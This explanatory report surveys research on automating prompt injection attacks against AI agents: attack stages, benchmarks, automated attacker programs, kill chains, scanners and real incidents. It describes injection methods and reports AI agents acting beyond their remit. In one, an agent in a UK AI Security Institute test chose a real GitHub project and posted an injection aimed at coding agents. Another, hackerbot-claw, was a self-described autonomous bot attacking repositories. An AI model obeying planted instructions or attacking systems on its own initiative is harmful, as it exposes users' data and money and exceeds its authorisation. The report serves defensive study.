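# Can prompt injection attacks be fully automated, and how fast can attackers adapt?

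## The stages of a prompt injection attack and what full automation would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that the model follows as instructions when it should have treated it as data or given it no authority. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name a day after Riley Goodside showed that one sentence in the input could make a GPT-3 translation prompt produce a taunt instead of a translation. Little was at stake then, but companies have since connected language models to tools for reading mail, browsing the web, moving money and running code. These systems, known as AI agents, can do real damage when they follow a stranger's instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attack techniques, lists exploits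 that vendors have confirmed, including one that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim and one that ran an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot.

People wrote the first prompt injections by hand, largely by trial and error. Whether a program can run the whole attack depends on which steps count as part of it, and published experiments usually cover only some of them.

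### How fetched text comes to act as an instruction

An agent works in a loop. The developer gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a user gives it a request. The model then picks a tool and fills in the details, ordinary software runs the tool, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a chat template joins the system prompt, the request and the tool results into the single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads at every step. The template adds special markers to show where each part came from, and nothing else separates the parts. The model processes a sentence in a fetched email through the same computation as a sentence from the developer.

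Developers intend models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message, and to give none to tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files, according to the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis compare. Models don't reliably follow this ranking, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text inside different source markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the "reasoning" probe with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. In that model, gpt-oss-20b, the score depended on the style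 of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

The same probes predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% when they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but when the researchers reworded their own test attack to keep its argument and remove its imitated style, its success rate on single attempts fell from 61% to 10%.

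In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the system fetches for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a file. Both override the instructions of an application or its user, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's safety training to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse.

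Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier, 2023), for example, describes machine-generated strings that got chatbots to break their safety rules, which is jailbreaking. The confusion matters here because much of the early work on automated attacks was on jailbreaks. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces a certain kind of text, but hijacking an agent requires a specific tool call with the correct details, as Hofer and colleagues stress. Success rates for jailbreaks therefore do not carry over to agent hijacking.

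### Detection, escape and payload

A prompt injection attack can conveniently be divided into the same stages as SQL injection, a much older attack. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless program builds its command by pasting a visitor's text between two quotation marks. The attacker first finds an input field that feeds such a command, usually by entering odd text and watching how the site responds. The attacker then types a quotation mark, which ends the quoted text early, so the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. Finally, the attacker adds an instruction, such as one to copy or delete a table.

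Prompt injection has counterparts to all of these stages. In the detection stage (not to be confused with a defender detecting attacks), the attacker finds a system that can be injected and a place to plant text. In the escape stage, the attacker gets the system to treat the planted text as an instruction rather than as data. In the payload stage, the attacker writes an instruction that makes the system do what they want.

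This is only a working division. Its closest precedent is HouYi, an attack program modelled on SQL injection that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) presented in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. HouYi built each injection from three parts: ordinary-looking input, so that the application would behave normally; a "separator", meant to cut the malicious text off from whatever came before it; and a "disruptor", which held the attacker's request. The separator and disruptor closely match escape and payload. HouYi has no detection stage because the researchers chose the applications themselves. Damianakis and Psounis instead separate how a text reaches the model, how it is built, what it requests and how the attacker searched for it. Other schemes are finer, such as a seven-step "promptware kill chain".

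A test case in Hofer and colleagues shows the stages in a harmless example. A user asks an office assistant who else is coming to a networking event. The assistant opens the calendar, where the event's entry contains planted text meant to make it email a short greeting to a stranger. Outside the laboratory, detection would mean learning that someone's assistant reads this calendar and can send email, and that an outsider can get text into the calendar, perhaps through an invitation. Escape means that the assistant acts on the planted text even though the user wanted only a list of guests. The payload succeeds only if the assistant calls the email tool with the right address, subject and message, so the attack fails if the assistant merely replies that it will send the greeting.

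*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides old but clear evidence that escape and payload can fail separately. It tested the same set of goals in four different wordings on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The weakest wording succeeded in under 4% of test cases and the strongest in about 58%. Since the goals were the same, the difference came from the escape. In another test, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two but never both, which means it treated the planted text as an instruction without completing the payload.

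The attacker's goal and the text around it need not be visibly separate, however. One method that Hofer and colleagues tested keeps the goal as a fixed string and searches for text to put around it. Another can write the whole message afresh for each case, so a single sentence may serve as both.

The comparison with SQL fails at the escape stage. SQL has a grammar in which a definite character closes a string. Defenders can therefore prevent injection permanently with parameterized queries, which pass the command and the visitor's data separately so that the database never reads the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for prompts, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a fellow engineer, glyph, who explains that "There's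 no formal syntax for AI like this". David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same point in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explaining that a model only ever predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

The missing grammar leaves defenders with no closing character to block, but it also makes attacks less reliable, because attackers have no such character that is sure to work. Liu and colleagues tried the tricks known in 2023 on ten commercial applications and got partial results on two. Several of the others processed the attack as more material. For example, a decision-making assistant told to ignore its instructions rephrased the order and went on with its analysis.

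Detection is harder for a related reason. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, points out that a database gives the same answer to the same input, while most language models pick their output partly at random. An injection can fail once and work on the next try, so a single failed test doesn't show that a system is safe. An apparent success can also be false, since a model may invent plausible "secret instructions" instead of leaking the real ones. A program that searches for injectable systems therefore has to repeat its probes and needs a way to verify apparent successes.

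### Three grades of automation

Writers use "automated" for attacks that require very different amounts of human work. At the least automated level, a person attacks with the help of tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one such exercise. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute devised new attacks on an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and used software to run the trials. The best existing attack had hijacked the agent in 11% of scenarios, with one attempt at each. The best new one succeeded in 81%, on user tasks that the team had not used to develop it.

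At the middle grade, someone else chooses the agent to attack, where to inject the text and what the agent should be made to do, and a program does the rest alone. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built one such system, AutoDojo, to test defences. It uses an attacker model, a language model that writes and revises injections. The program can write to at least one item that the agent will read, and it can submit candidates repeatedly and see which succeed. It has no information about which defence is running or what the user will ask. Such a program handles the escape and the wording of the payload, but no part of the detection stage.

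Full automation would require a program that also picks its own targets and finds places to plant text. A person could still set the general aim, such as stealing passwords, because that one decision would apply to any number of victims.

Nearly all the experiments belong to the middle grade, though some that appear to belong there involved a good deal of human work. Ma and colleagues note that the attacks Nasr and colleagues used to break many published defences often relied on human involvement. HouYi came closer to working alone in one respect, because it inferred an application's purpose from documentation and sample exchanges. Liu and colleagues tested it on 36 applications in 2023 and found 31 vulnerable, but they had picked all 36 from a public directory. A high success rate at this grade shows how well a program attacks a system that someone has already selected and given it access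 to. It doesn't measure how easily the program would have found that system.

### What the experiments count

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in June 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the workplace chat service Slack, and an office suite with email, calendar and files, all filled with invented data. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs; Hofer and colleagues report that the current version has more than 900 pairs.

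The benchmark's data contain placeholders in places where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as an email body. Each user task lists the tool calls it requires, so the software can look up which placeholders the agent will read and pass them to the attack. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the detection stage. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example by transferring money or sending an email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

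AgentDojo shipped with static attacks, which are texts that a tester reuses unchanged against every target. Its creators warned against judging a defence by these alone and designed the framework to accept adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the target and its defences behave. AutoDojo builds on the framework to run adaptive attacks, as does the attack program *AutoPI* (November 2026).

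A query, or attempt, is one run of the target system on one candidate injection. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker reaches the goal. A test may be a single attempt or a whole scenario, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was used and how many attempts were allowed. Success within k attempts is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once in the first k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, ten attempts give about a 40% chance.

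The formula does not apply to an average success rate, because real scenarios differ in difficulty. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times over five injection tasks, average success on the 2024 Claude model rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, but in about a fifth no attempt succeeded. Some papers also count whole searches instead of single attempts. The "Success@N" of Hofer and colleagues allows N complete searches for an injection, and each search can take dozens of queries.

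Access matters as much as the number of attempts. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and use them to calculate which changes to a text will help. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe results, as is normal for an outsider attacking a commercial model. Black-box access also varies. The attacker model in Hofer and colleagues receives the agent's full reply and its tool calls, whereas AutoDojo's gets only a report of whether an injection succeeded. Attackers who lack access to their target can develop an injection on a model they control and hope it transfers, meaning that it works on a model or task other than the one it was made for.

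## The main views on how soon the whole attack will be automated

Most published experiments give the program a target and a place to plant text, so people still disagree about how close attackers are to automating the rest of the attack. Some researchers and security practitioners think programs can already do the hard part, which is writing an injection that works. Others reply that human experts still find attacks that programs miss, and that many attackers can't practise on their target. A third group thinks defenders shouldn't wait for the answer, because an injection written by hand can also do great damage.

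### Automation is here or close

Ma and colleagues, who built the attack program AutoDojo, make the case most directly. They describe a realistic attacker as "anyone who can post content the agent might read" and can pay for time on a leading language model. The attacker also has to learn which injections work, and they argue that the attack itself can reveal this. For example, an attacker whose injections redirect payments can count the payments that arrive, even without seeing the failed attempts.

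Ma and colleagues' technical argument is that writing an injection is a search problem, and that language models search well. They compare their program, AutoDojo, to evolution. It keeps a ranked list of injections as its population, revises and combines the best ones, much as mutation and crossover do, and uses the success rate as the measure of fitness. Evolution makes changes at random, but a language model can use the ranked list to work out why some injections failed and what kind of defence may be blocking them, then write the next candidate accordingly. They therefore expect a few rounds to be enough. They also designed the program to take in new tricks that researchers publish, either as starting texts or as described strategies, so it should improve as the field does.

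OpenAI has gone further and trained a model specifically to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that their model finds more successful injections than human red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its flaws. They trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, so as either side improved, the other had a harder opponent to practise against. The researchers expect this to continue, with training against more robust models producing stronger attackers. If they are right, better defences alone won't make automated attacks obsolete.

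GPT-Red had advantages that few outsiders would have. During training it could query the defending model a limited number of times, and it sometimes saw everything the defender did in response. Before it manipulated a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, the researchers gave it a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so criminals can't download it. The paper is better evidence of what a well-funded laboratory can build than of what most attackers have.

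*Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026) describes how one practitioner used commercial tools to attack a test agent he had built. Each handwritten variant of an injection took him two or three minutes to plant, run and judge, so testing a hundred was impractical. He then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write, test and refine the variants while he did other things. When he moved his agent to a newer Claude model, the injections that had worked stopped working. He restarted the process with the old injections as reference material, and after several rounds it produced new ones that succeeded.

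That is a good example of fast adaptation, but Guy had chosen the page to poison, fixed the question the user would ask, and divided the goal into six stages of increasing difficulty. He also suspects that someone with more experience could have found a working injection by hand much sooner than he did.

The most alarming forecasts concern injections that spread by themselves. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) described Morris II, a research demonstration in which planted text makes an AI system copy the text and pass it on. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler thinks a criminal version could be one of the first big AI hacks. In his scenario, attackers spend months or years collecting email addresses and other places where an AI system may read incoming text, then wait until many people let AI read their mail. Each hijacked assistant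 sends out its owner's data and forwards the injection to the owner's contacts. He thinks this will probably happen in late 2026 or early 2027, when he expects freely available models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

A worm of this kind would avoid much of the detection stage, since every victim's address book supplies new targets. People would still have to compile the first list and prepare the attack, and the same text would have to work on assistants that run different models behind different defences. Miessler assumes that attackers will have injections that can do this, which is one of the main points in dispute. In July 2026 Willison described a narrower worm with fewer requirements, Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document get copied into the document that Copilot is helping to write. The new document can then infect others, but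 only when someone uses it as source material.

In one unplanned case, an AI agent also attempted the whole attack, choosing the target, the place and the method without instructions to do so. Willison reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. One agent searched the code-hosting site GitHub and chose a project that it apparently mistook for part of its exercise. Among other attacks on the project, it posted a bug report containing an injection aimed at coding agents. The institute says the attempts failed.

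### Parts are automated, but the whole is not

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known statement of the opposing case. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drew on the history of two older fields. In computer security, attackers use plenty of software, but new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity, except where the problem reduces to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. In image recognition, by contrast, algorithms that need little computing power turned out to be far better than people at finding small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it.

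Nasr and colleagues concluded that attacking a language model has more in common with computer security than with attacking an image classifier, which was how researchers first approached it. They found the existing attack programs slow, expensive and hard to tune. Their own programs broke most of the defences they tried, but entrants in their public competition also broke scenarios that the search program could not. They limited this claim to the present, with phrases such as "at least for now".

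An earlier paper by two of the same researchers and others, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), explains why programs might struggle. An attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts and calculate which adjustments help, whereas text consists of separate words, and there are too many possible texts to explore. The paper adds that goals such as "harmful" output have no formula for a program to maximise. Many of the attacks that people invent also depend on personas, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to turn into a score.

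The point about vague goals applies more to jailbreaking than to hijacking agents, because software can easily check whether money has moved. Chen, Zhang and Tramer identify a different difficulty for prompt injection in *Learning to Inject* (February 2026). The only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, and random attempts almost never do, so an attacking program has little to learn from. They wrote that the strongest methods still relied on human red-teamers, and proposed their own trained attacker as a way for automated methods to catch up.

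The same difficulty returned with stronger targets. *Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 paper that also presents a trained attacker, reports that earlier trained attackers found no successful attacks on the leading models, so they had no reward to learn from. It identifies GPT-Red as the only method already reported to succeed. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since the claim that programs could not match skilled people was easier to defend in October 2025 than it is now, at least for programs built by well-funded laboratories.

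The need for access to the target is a separate obstacle from writing good injections. Hofer and colleagues agree that programs can find working injections without human red-teamers, but in June 2026 they called the threat "credible but model-dependent" because injections they had developed on a small open model mostly failed on leading commercial ones. They conclude that the need for access to the target "remains a meaningful barrier for attackers", and they leave open whether this will last as open models improve. Their test of transfer between models used strings of odd-looking tokens optimized on a single small model, so it doesn't settle whether fluent injections written by a much stronger attacker model would transfer equally badly.

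*Learning to Inject* also cautions that attackers rarely have access to the system they want to attack, and treats seeing that system's full output as an unrealistic advantage. AutoDojo works without that output, but its attacker can still submit text repeatedly and tell when an attempt succeeds. The two sides agree that attackers get some information, but disagree about how much, and about how many attempts a live system would allow before someone noticed.

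The four papers arguing that the obstacles will last, led by Nasr, Rando, Chen and Hofer, offer less independent support for one another than their number suggests, because Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is an author of all four. In a direct response to the October 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues value its attacks as a test of the worst case, but object that the human involvement in many of them makes them hard to reproduce or scale up. They were discussing how to test defences, but the point also applies to crime. An attack that takes an expert several days may be worth mounting against a bank, but hardly against thousands of small businesses one at a time.

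### Automation is not the deciding question

The security writer Bruce Schneier and three colleagues think that the debate concentrates too much on the moment of injection. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argued in January that prompt injections have developed into "promptware", prompts that behave like malware. A kill chain is a security term for an attack described as a series of steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Theirs has seven:

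1. Initial access: the attacker gets malicious text into the material that the model reads.
2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do things that its training or its developer forbids. The researchers equate this step with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model works out which data, services and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text lodges in the agent's memory or in a store of documents, so that it takes effect again later.
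5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from the internet, which lets the attacker change the goal.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, devices or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, commits fraud or runs code.

Attackers may skip steps or combine them. Unlike the detection stage, reconnaissance begins after the break-in, and the victim's own model carries it out. An attacker could therefore write and plant a simple text by hand and leave much of the later planning to the hijacked agent.

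Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents to show that such chains exist. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more steps, but in their introduction they count at least 15. One example began with an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly broadcast the user. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay for Lawfare, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that this attack included neither reconnaissance nor command and control. An email worm they describe also lacked both steps.

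They play down automation because an indirect injection scales without extra work. One poisoned web page can compromise every user whose assistant retrieves it, whether a program wrote the text in a minute or a person spent a month on it. They also believe that current language models can't be made immune. Schneier had said in August 2025, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The essay therefore recommends a defence that "assumes initial access will occur" and tries to stop the later steps of the attack, for example by restricting what the agent may do.

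Willison has long given similar advice. He warns against the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents attackers from stealing the data. In June 2026 he praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it restricts outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of relying on an AI system's judgement. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

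Fixed rules can also have gaps. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around the restrictions on which web addresses Claude's chat assistant may visit. Paul led the assistant through a series of nested links that spelled out personal details about its user, and Anthropic then closed the gap. Attackers could also use programs to search for such flaws. Limiting the damage makes sense under any forecast, but the speed of automated attacks still affects how long a flaw in those limits goes unexploited.

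### Who has changed position in 2026

Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao of OpenAI co-wrote both the October 2025 paper, which found that people were often the better attackers, and the July 2026 paper on GPT-Red, which reports that a program did better. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier paper counted a scenario as broken if anyone in a large group of competitors broke it, while the later one compared average success rates. A program can beat the average person and still miss an attack that someone in a large group finds. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may come up with situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

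Willison has come to think that prompt injection attacks are harder to carry out, but his advice hasn't changed. On 24 March he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI", because they don't behave the same way every time. By 26 June he had read about a public challenge in which thousands of emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and he thought the AI labs' training did "appear effective" in making injections much harder. He still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible harm, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

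Some people at Anthropic are more confident. Cat Wu, who works on its coding agent Claude Code, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", referring to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. If she is right, all the forecasts of automated attack are too pessimistic, at least for that product. Willison replied on 8 August that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. On 27 August he reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had got malicious code past auto mode, and repeated that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Willison later added that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed instructions from the attacker's website.

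### The questions in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Can programs find targets? Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a place to plant text, and Miessler expects people to spend months compiling lists of them.
2. How many tries does a working injection take? Ma and colleagues expect an informed search to need few, whereas Nasr and colleagues found the automated methods of 2025 slow and costly.
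3. Can real attackers get those tries? A laboratory can query its own copy of an agent as often as it likes. An outsider may have to practise on a substitute, or on the live system while its owner is watching.
4. Is human invention still needed? GPT-Red developed strategies through training, but *AutoPI*, from November 2026, works through a fixed catalogue of known techniques instead of relying on strategies that its attacker model comes up with.

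## Whether programs can find injectable systems on their own

Researchers have studied the detection stage less than the escape or payload stages. A program working alone would first have to list the places where outside text can reach a model. It would then put a harmless test instruction in each one and work out from the system's behaviour whether the model had followed it.

Scanners can already find SQL injection flaws automatically, because databases give definite signals. The scanner types a stray quotation mark into each field of a website, and a vulnerable site often returns a syntax error. It can also submit one condition that is always true and another that is always false. If the two pages differ, the database has run the submitted text as part of a command.

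A language model doesn't return a syntax error when a test instruction has no effect. The text may never have reached the model, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have read it and treated it as data. An outsider usually can't tell which happened. In an indirect attack, the outsider may not see the system's reply at all, because it goes to the user.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

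Because a model's output varies at random, Selvi advises testers to send the same text, or slight variations of it, many times. Suppose that a vulnerable system obeys a certain test instruction 20% of the time. A single test will miss the flaw 80% of the time, but 14 independent tests give a 1 − 0.8^14 = 95.6% chance of seeing the system obey at least once. If the system obeys only 5% of the time, a 95% chance takes 59 tests, and at 1% it takes 299. A scanner has to repeat the tests at every place where text might enter.

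Assuming that attempts are independent is generous, because repetition helps when chance decides the outcome but not when a system always rejects one particular wording. Fourteen failures with one text are good evidence that the system obeys it less than 20% of the time, but weak evidence about any other text. Selvi also notes that testing takes longer when the target permits fewer connections. Unlike attackers, professional testers can ask the owner to raise the limit or make the model's output less random.

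Repeating the tests also produces more false alarms. If a scanner wrongly counts 1% of innocent replies as obedience, it will flag about 13% of safe systems over 14 tests. If 100 of 10,000 systems are injectable, it will find about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 1,300 others. A second round of tests would remove most of these errors if they were random, but not if they came from chatbots that regularly quote the test instruction back, which the scanner counts as obedience.

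An agent's tool calls are better evidence for guiding an automated search than its written replies. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a tester that records which tools an agent calls and in what order. When a test text fails but causes a new sequence of calls, the program keeps that text as a starting point for further tests. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4.1 running the agent, they report a 33% improvement over testing without this information. People still had to supply the user's task, the attacker's goals and a copy of the agent modified to record its tool calls. An attacker would rarely have such a record for someone else's agent.

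### Systems with public code

Programs find injectable systems most easily when they can read how the systems work. Many software projects on GitHub publish "workflows", files that tell GitHub what to run when something happens in the project. Some workflows call an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone can file. For example, a workflow in the repository for OpenAI's coding agent Codex put each new report's title and body into an agent's prompt, then passed the agent's answer to a script that labelled the report.

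*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces such routes. It tracks how text from outsiders can reach an agent's prompt and how the agent's output can reach later commands, then discards routes that only trusted users can trigger. The program analysed 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes and reported 519 as injectable. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported before.

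Four other scanners each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts on the same files but caught fewer than 80 of the 496 cases. The comparison favours the new program because all 496 cases came from its own reports. Wang and colleagues also checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and found 13 cases the new program had missed.

The 12 minutes don't include the time the team spent collecting the files, describing (with a language model's help) how each reusable AI component takes in and passes on text, and reviewing the results. The 496 verdicts don't measure how often each model would obey a planted instruction. The program automates the search for places where text can enter, but the escape remains a separate problem.

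In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking GitHub projects. According to Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), it described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It scanned public projects for 47 patterns of weakness and attacked at least seven projects. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* puts the claimed size of the scan at about 47,000 repositories. Every success that Sharma describes came from ordinary code injection, which doesn't need a language model in the target.

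But the bot did find AI systems that read text from outsiders. One project had set its AI code reviewer to run for any GitHub user. The bot submitted a change that replaced the reviewer's project instructions with the bot's own, then tried again with a subtler version. The reviewer, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised both attempts and refused.

Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, describe two more attempts, against an agent that sorts bug reports for the monitoring company Datadog. Both failed, although the attacker evidently knew some of the defensive instructions in the agent's system prompt, because the planted text mentioned them.

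In all four attempts, the attacker got through the detection stage but failed at the escape. The reverse happens in a laboratory where researchers supply the target. It is unclear how much of the work the bot did alone. The claim that it was autonomous comes from the account itself, and a person may have written the index or chosen among the results. The agent that attacked a stranger's project during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 is a clearer case of a program choosing its own target. It also found that target on GitHub, where code and settings are open to anyone.

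### Testing a copy of the product

Reading code doesn't establish whether a suspected flaw can be exploited in practice. An attacker can test this safely by installing a copy of the software and attacking the copy.

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a 2025 software engineering conference paper, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested chatbots that turn a user's question into a database command. They searched GitHub for code that connects a language model to a database and installed five of the applications they found. Two security analysts each had up to three hours with each application. The team also trained a small language model to write attacks, using 361 example prompts written by people, and gave it up to 40 tries at each attack.

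The trained model succeeded in 11 of 23 combinations of attack, application and underlying model, and the analysts succeeded in 22. The trained model succeeded in nine of the 11 combinations that used GPT-3.5 but only two of the 12 that used GPT-4. Both were 2023 versions, so the scores are out of date, but the division of labour is still informative. People chose the applications, defined the attacks and wrote the examples, and the program searched for a prompt that worked.

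In *AgentLens* (November 2026), Lv, Chen and colleagues automated considerably more. Their program reads an agent's source code, marks likely weaknesses and built-in safeguards, and traces routes by which text from an outsider could reach risky operations, such as running a command. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes a test for each route, and the program runs it on a working copy of the agent.

Lv and colleagues ran the program on five popular open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes on each. It traced 70 routes and triggered 44 real flaws, not all of them prompt injections. Of the 12 that have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, several allow instructions hidden in a project's documentation or code comments to steer the agent, while one is an unencrypted login step. On another agent, OpenClaw, the program found 15 of 20 known flaws. Without the program, Claude Opus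 4.6 found at most two in each of three runs.

People picked the agents, decided in advance what would count as a violation, and checked the findings. Lv and colleagues intend the program for developers testing their own agents before release. But all five agents are open source, so an attacker could run something similar. A flaw in a product affects everyone who uses that version.

Other tools with similar names don't search for targets. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a program that starts from known injection patterns and tests an AI browser the tester has already chosen. In April 2026 the security researcher joe-b-security described an "automated prompt injection scanner", in which one model directs others, in *Automating Novel Prompt Injection Discovery for Mozilla's 0din*. The scanner looks for ways to jailbreak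 well-known models, or get past their safety training, for a programme that pays for such discoveries. The researcher supplied the catalogue of techniques and many of the scripts.

### Live chatbots seen from outside

Most companies don't publish their chatbot's code, but many chatbots leave recognisable traces in the web page. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, identified the text that each of 17 website chatbot plugins leaves in a page's code. They searched for this text in an August 2024 archive covering 38.3 million domains and found 10,417 sites that contained it.

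Kaya and colleagues found the sites automatically, but they could not fully automate checking whether the chatbots worked, because the plugins communicate in different ways and some demand an email address or consent before they answer. They wrote automatic checks for three popular plugins and visited a random sample of 200 sites themselves. Only 125 of the 200 had a chatbot that answered. Many of the others failed because the owner's account with the model provider had run out of credit.

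The team then checked whether outsiders' text reached the chatbots, without planting any of its own. They picked 100 online shops that used the same plugin and had working chatbots. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The team asked those 36 chatbots about complaints that customers had already posted, and 13 replied with details from the reviews. The true number may be higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

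A language model could probably write such questions and read the answers, so this step looks ready to automate. The test is also harmless and hard for a shop to notice. But it shows only that a review can reach the model, which might still treat an instruction in the review as data and not follow it.

### Planting text widely and waiting

Attackers who use indirect injection might avoid searching for injectable systems by planting the same text in many places and waiting for a vulnerable agent to read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) surveys existing examples, so some people evidently do plant injections in public.

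The two surveys of real systems suggest how much effort an attacker would waste by trying every target. Kaya and colleagues confirmed that customers' text reached the chatbot in 13 of the 41 shops that accept it, or about a third. Wang and colleagues confirmed exploitable workflows in 440 of 10,792 GitHub repositories, or about one in 25. An attacker who posted an injection to every repository would leave thousands of public messages to reach those 440. A program can find most of them in minutes, so scanning is the better choice wherever the settings are public.

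Waiting makes more sense for ordinary web pages, because nobody can list their readers in advance. The attacker then has to learn who has read the planted text. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) put harmless marker text on websites, left it there for two months, and then asked AI chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that repeats a marker has taken in the text. This works for public chatbots because anyone can question them. An attacker can't question a stranger's private assistant, so the planted text has to make the assistant contact the attacker or do something else the attacker can see. For that, the escape and the payload must already work, and if nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether agents refused the text or never read it.

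The text also has to work on agents that the attacker knows nothing about, so it can't rely on a particular tool or file, only on abilities that many agents share. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page, 5% of them have the ability the payload requires, and 1% of those obey. The attacker gets five victims. That could be enough for a thief who doesn't care who the victims are, but it would be a poor way to reach a particular company. Waiting for agents to read the page saves the attacker from searching for individual victims, but someone still has to guess what kind of agent will come and what it can do.

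### What outsiders can't see

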